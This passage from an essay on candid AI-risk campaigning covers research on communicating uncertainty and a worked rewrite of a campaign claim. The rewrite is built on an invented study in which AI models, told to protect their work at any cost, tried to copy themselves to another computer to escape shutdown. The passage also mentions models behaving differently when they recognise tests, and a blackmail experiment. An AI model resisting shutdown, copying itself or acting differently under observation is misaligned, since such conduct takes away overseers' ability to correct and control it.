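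Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) studied that kind of admission in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague wording, such as saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Numerical ranges reduced trust less. This suggests that someone who puts the chance of disaster between 2 and 20 per cent would do better to give the range than just call the risk uncertain. However, readers might react differently to a range for extinction risk, because nobody can calculate a margin of error for it as official statisticians can for unemployment.

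In a later British study, John Kerr and colleagues (2022) gave people either a persuasive message about nuclear power or a balanced one that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers found the balanced message more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly. In a similar experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, the two messages were trusted about equally and had similar effects on people's intentions. In both experiments, people who began neutral or hostile trusted the balanced version more. Balanced messages may therefore help a campaign that needs votes from sceptical legislators but hurt one that only wants to stir up its existing supporters.

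### Rewriting one campaign sentence

A few working habits can make a campaign's claims depend more closely on the facts. Suppose a group wants to advertise this sentence:

> AI models are already copying themselves to escape shutdown.

The group bases it on an invented study of five models. Researchers gave each model access to a spare computer, told it to protect its work no matter what, and said they would shut it down. One model tried to copy itself in 9 of 100 runs, another tried in 14, and the other three never tried. When the researchers left out the instruction to protect its work, none of the five tried in 100 runs each.

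The group should first link the sentence to the study. Claims lose their conditions as people retell them, and a link lets a journalist read the original instead of relying on the latest retelling. It also lets readers see when two alarming stories come from the same experiment.

The advertisement should state the main test condition, because most people won't follow the link. Leaving it out, as many reports of Anthropic's blackmail experiment did, would make readers think that models try to copy themselves in ordinary use. The group also shouldn't claim that models never do this without the instruction. A model that tried to copy itself in 3 per cent of runs without it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never doing so in 100 runs.

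Next, the group should show the text to someone who disagrees with it, such as an engineer at one of the companies. People who know a subject well often can't see what a newcomer will infer, as the organisers of the OpenAI protest discovered. The engineer might point out that the models had copied only part of their files, so the copies could never have run. The accurate wording would then be "tried to copy themselves" rather than "copying themselves". An opponent should be able to point out errors but not veto the text, since they may want to weaken it for their own reasons.

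If a campaign publishes a mistake despite its checks, the correction should appear in the same place and reach about as many people. If a million people see a false claim and the campaign corrects it in a newsletter with 10,000 readers, at least 99 per cent of those who saw the claim will not learn of the mistake from the newsletter.

Finally, the group should announce what result would make it change its message. Otherwise it could act like the campaign that follows sixty tests and publicises only the alarming results. It might promise to withdraw the claim about current models if none of next year's five leading models tries to copy itself in 300 runs each under the same instruction. A model that tried to copy itself in 1 per cent of runs would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 300 without an attempt. Because some models recognise tests and may behave differently during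 them, a clean result would justify dropping this claim but not declaring the models safe.

The advertisement could now read:

> In a safety test, two of five AI models tried to copy themselves to another computer when researchers told them to protect their work at any cost. None tried without that instruction. We fear that future models will, and that people could lose control of them.

This takes about twenty seconds to read aloud. A poster could say "Told to protect their work at any cost, some AI models try to copy themselves." Both versions are less frightening than the original, because the original claimed more than the researchers had found. The longer one also explains why the group is worried and keeps that worry separate from the test result.

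### When only one side is candid

One objection to these rules is that they put a campaign at a disadvantage against opponents who don't follow them. While the campaign explains its test conditions, an industry group can run an advertisement saying that regulation will hand the future to China. The nuclear power experiment suggests that the disadvantage is real, since the less trusted message won more support.

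A candid campaign can choose its strongest evidence and argue forcefully for a law, provided it doesn't leave people with a false belief about what the evidence shows. It doesn't have to make its opponents' case for them. Exaggeration can also hurt a campaign, because legislators deal with the same groups year after year and hear from lobbyists who will gladly point it out. A senator who already distrusts the campaign needs only one good example to dismiss the rest of what it says.

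This reply is weaker in the last week of an election, when a misleading advertisement might go unexposed until after the vote. A candid campaign could lose a contest it would otherwise have won. But if it makes an exception to candor whenever the stakes are high, it will make one for nearly everything it says about extinction, and companies that believe AI will cure diseases can use the same excuse. Campaigners also rely on their own movement's claims when they decide which laws to demand, so exaggerations that win votes may lead them to demand the wrong laws.
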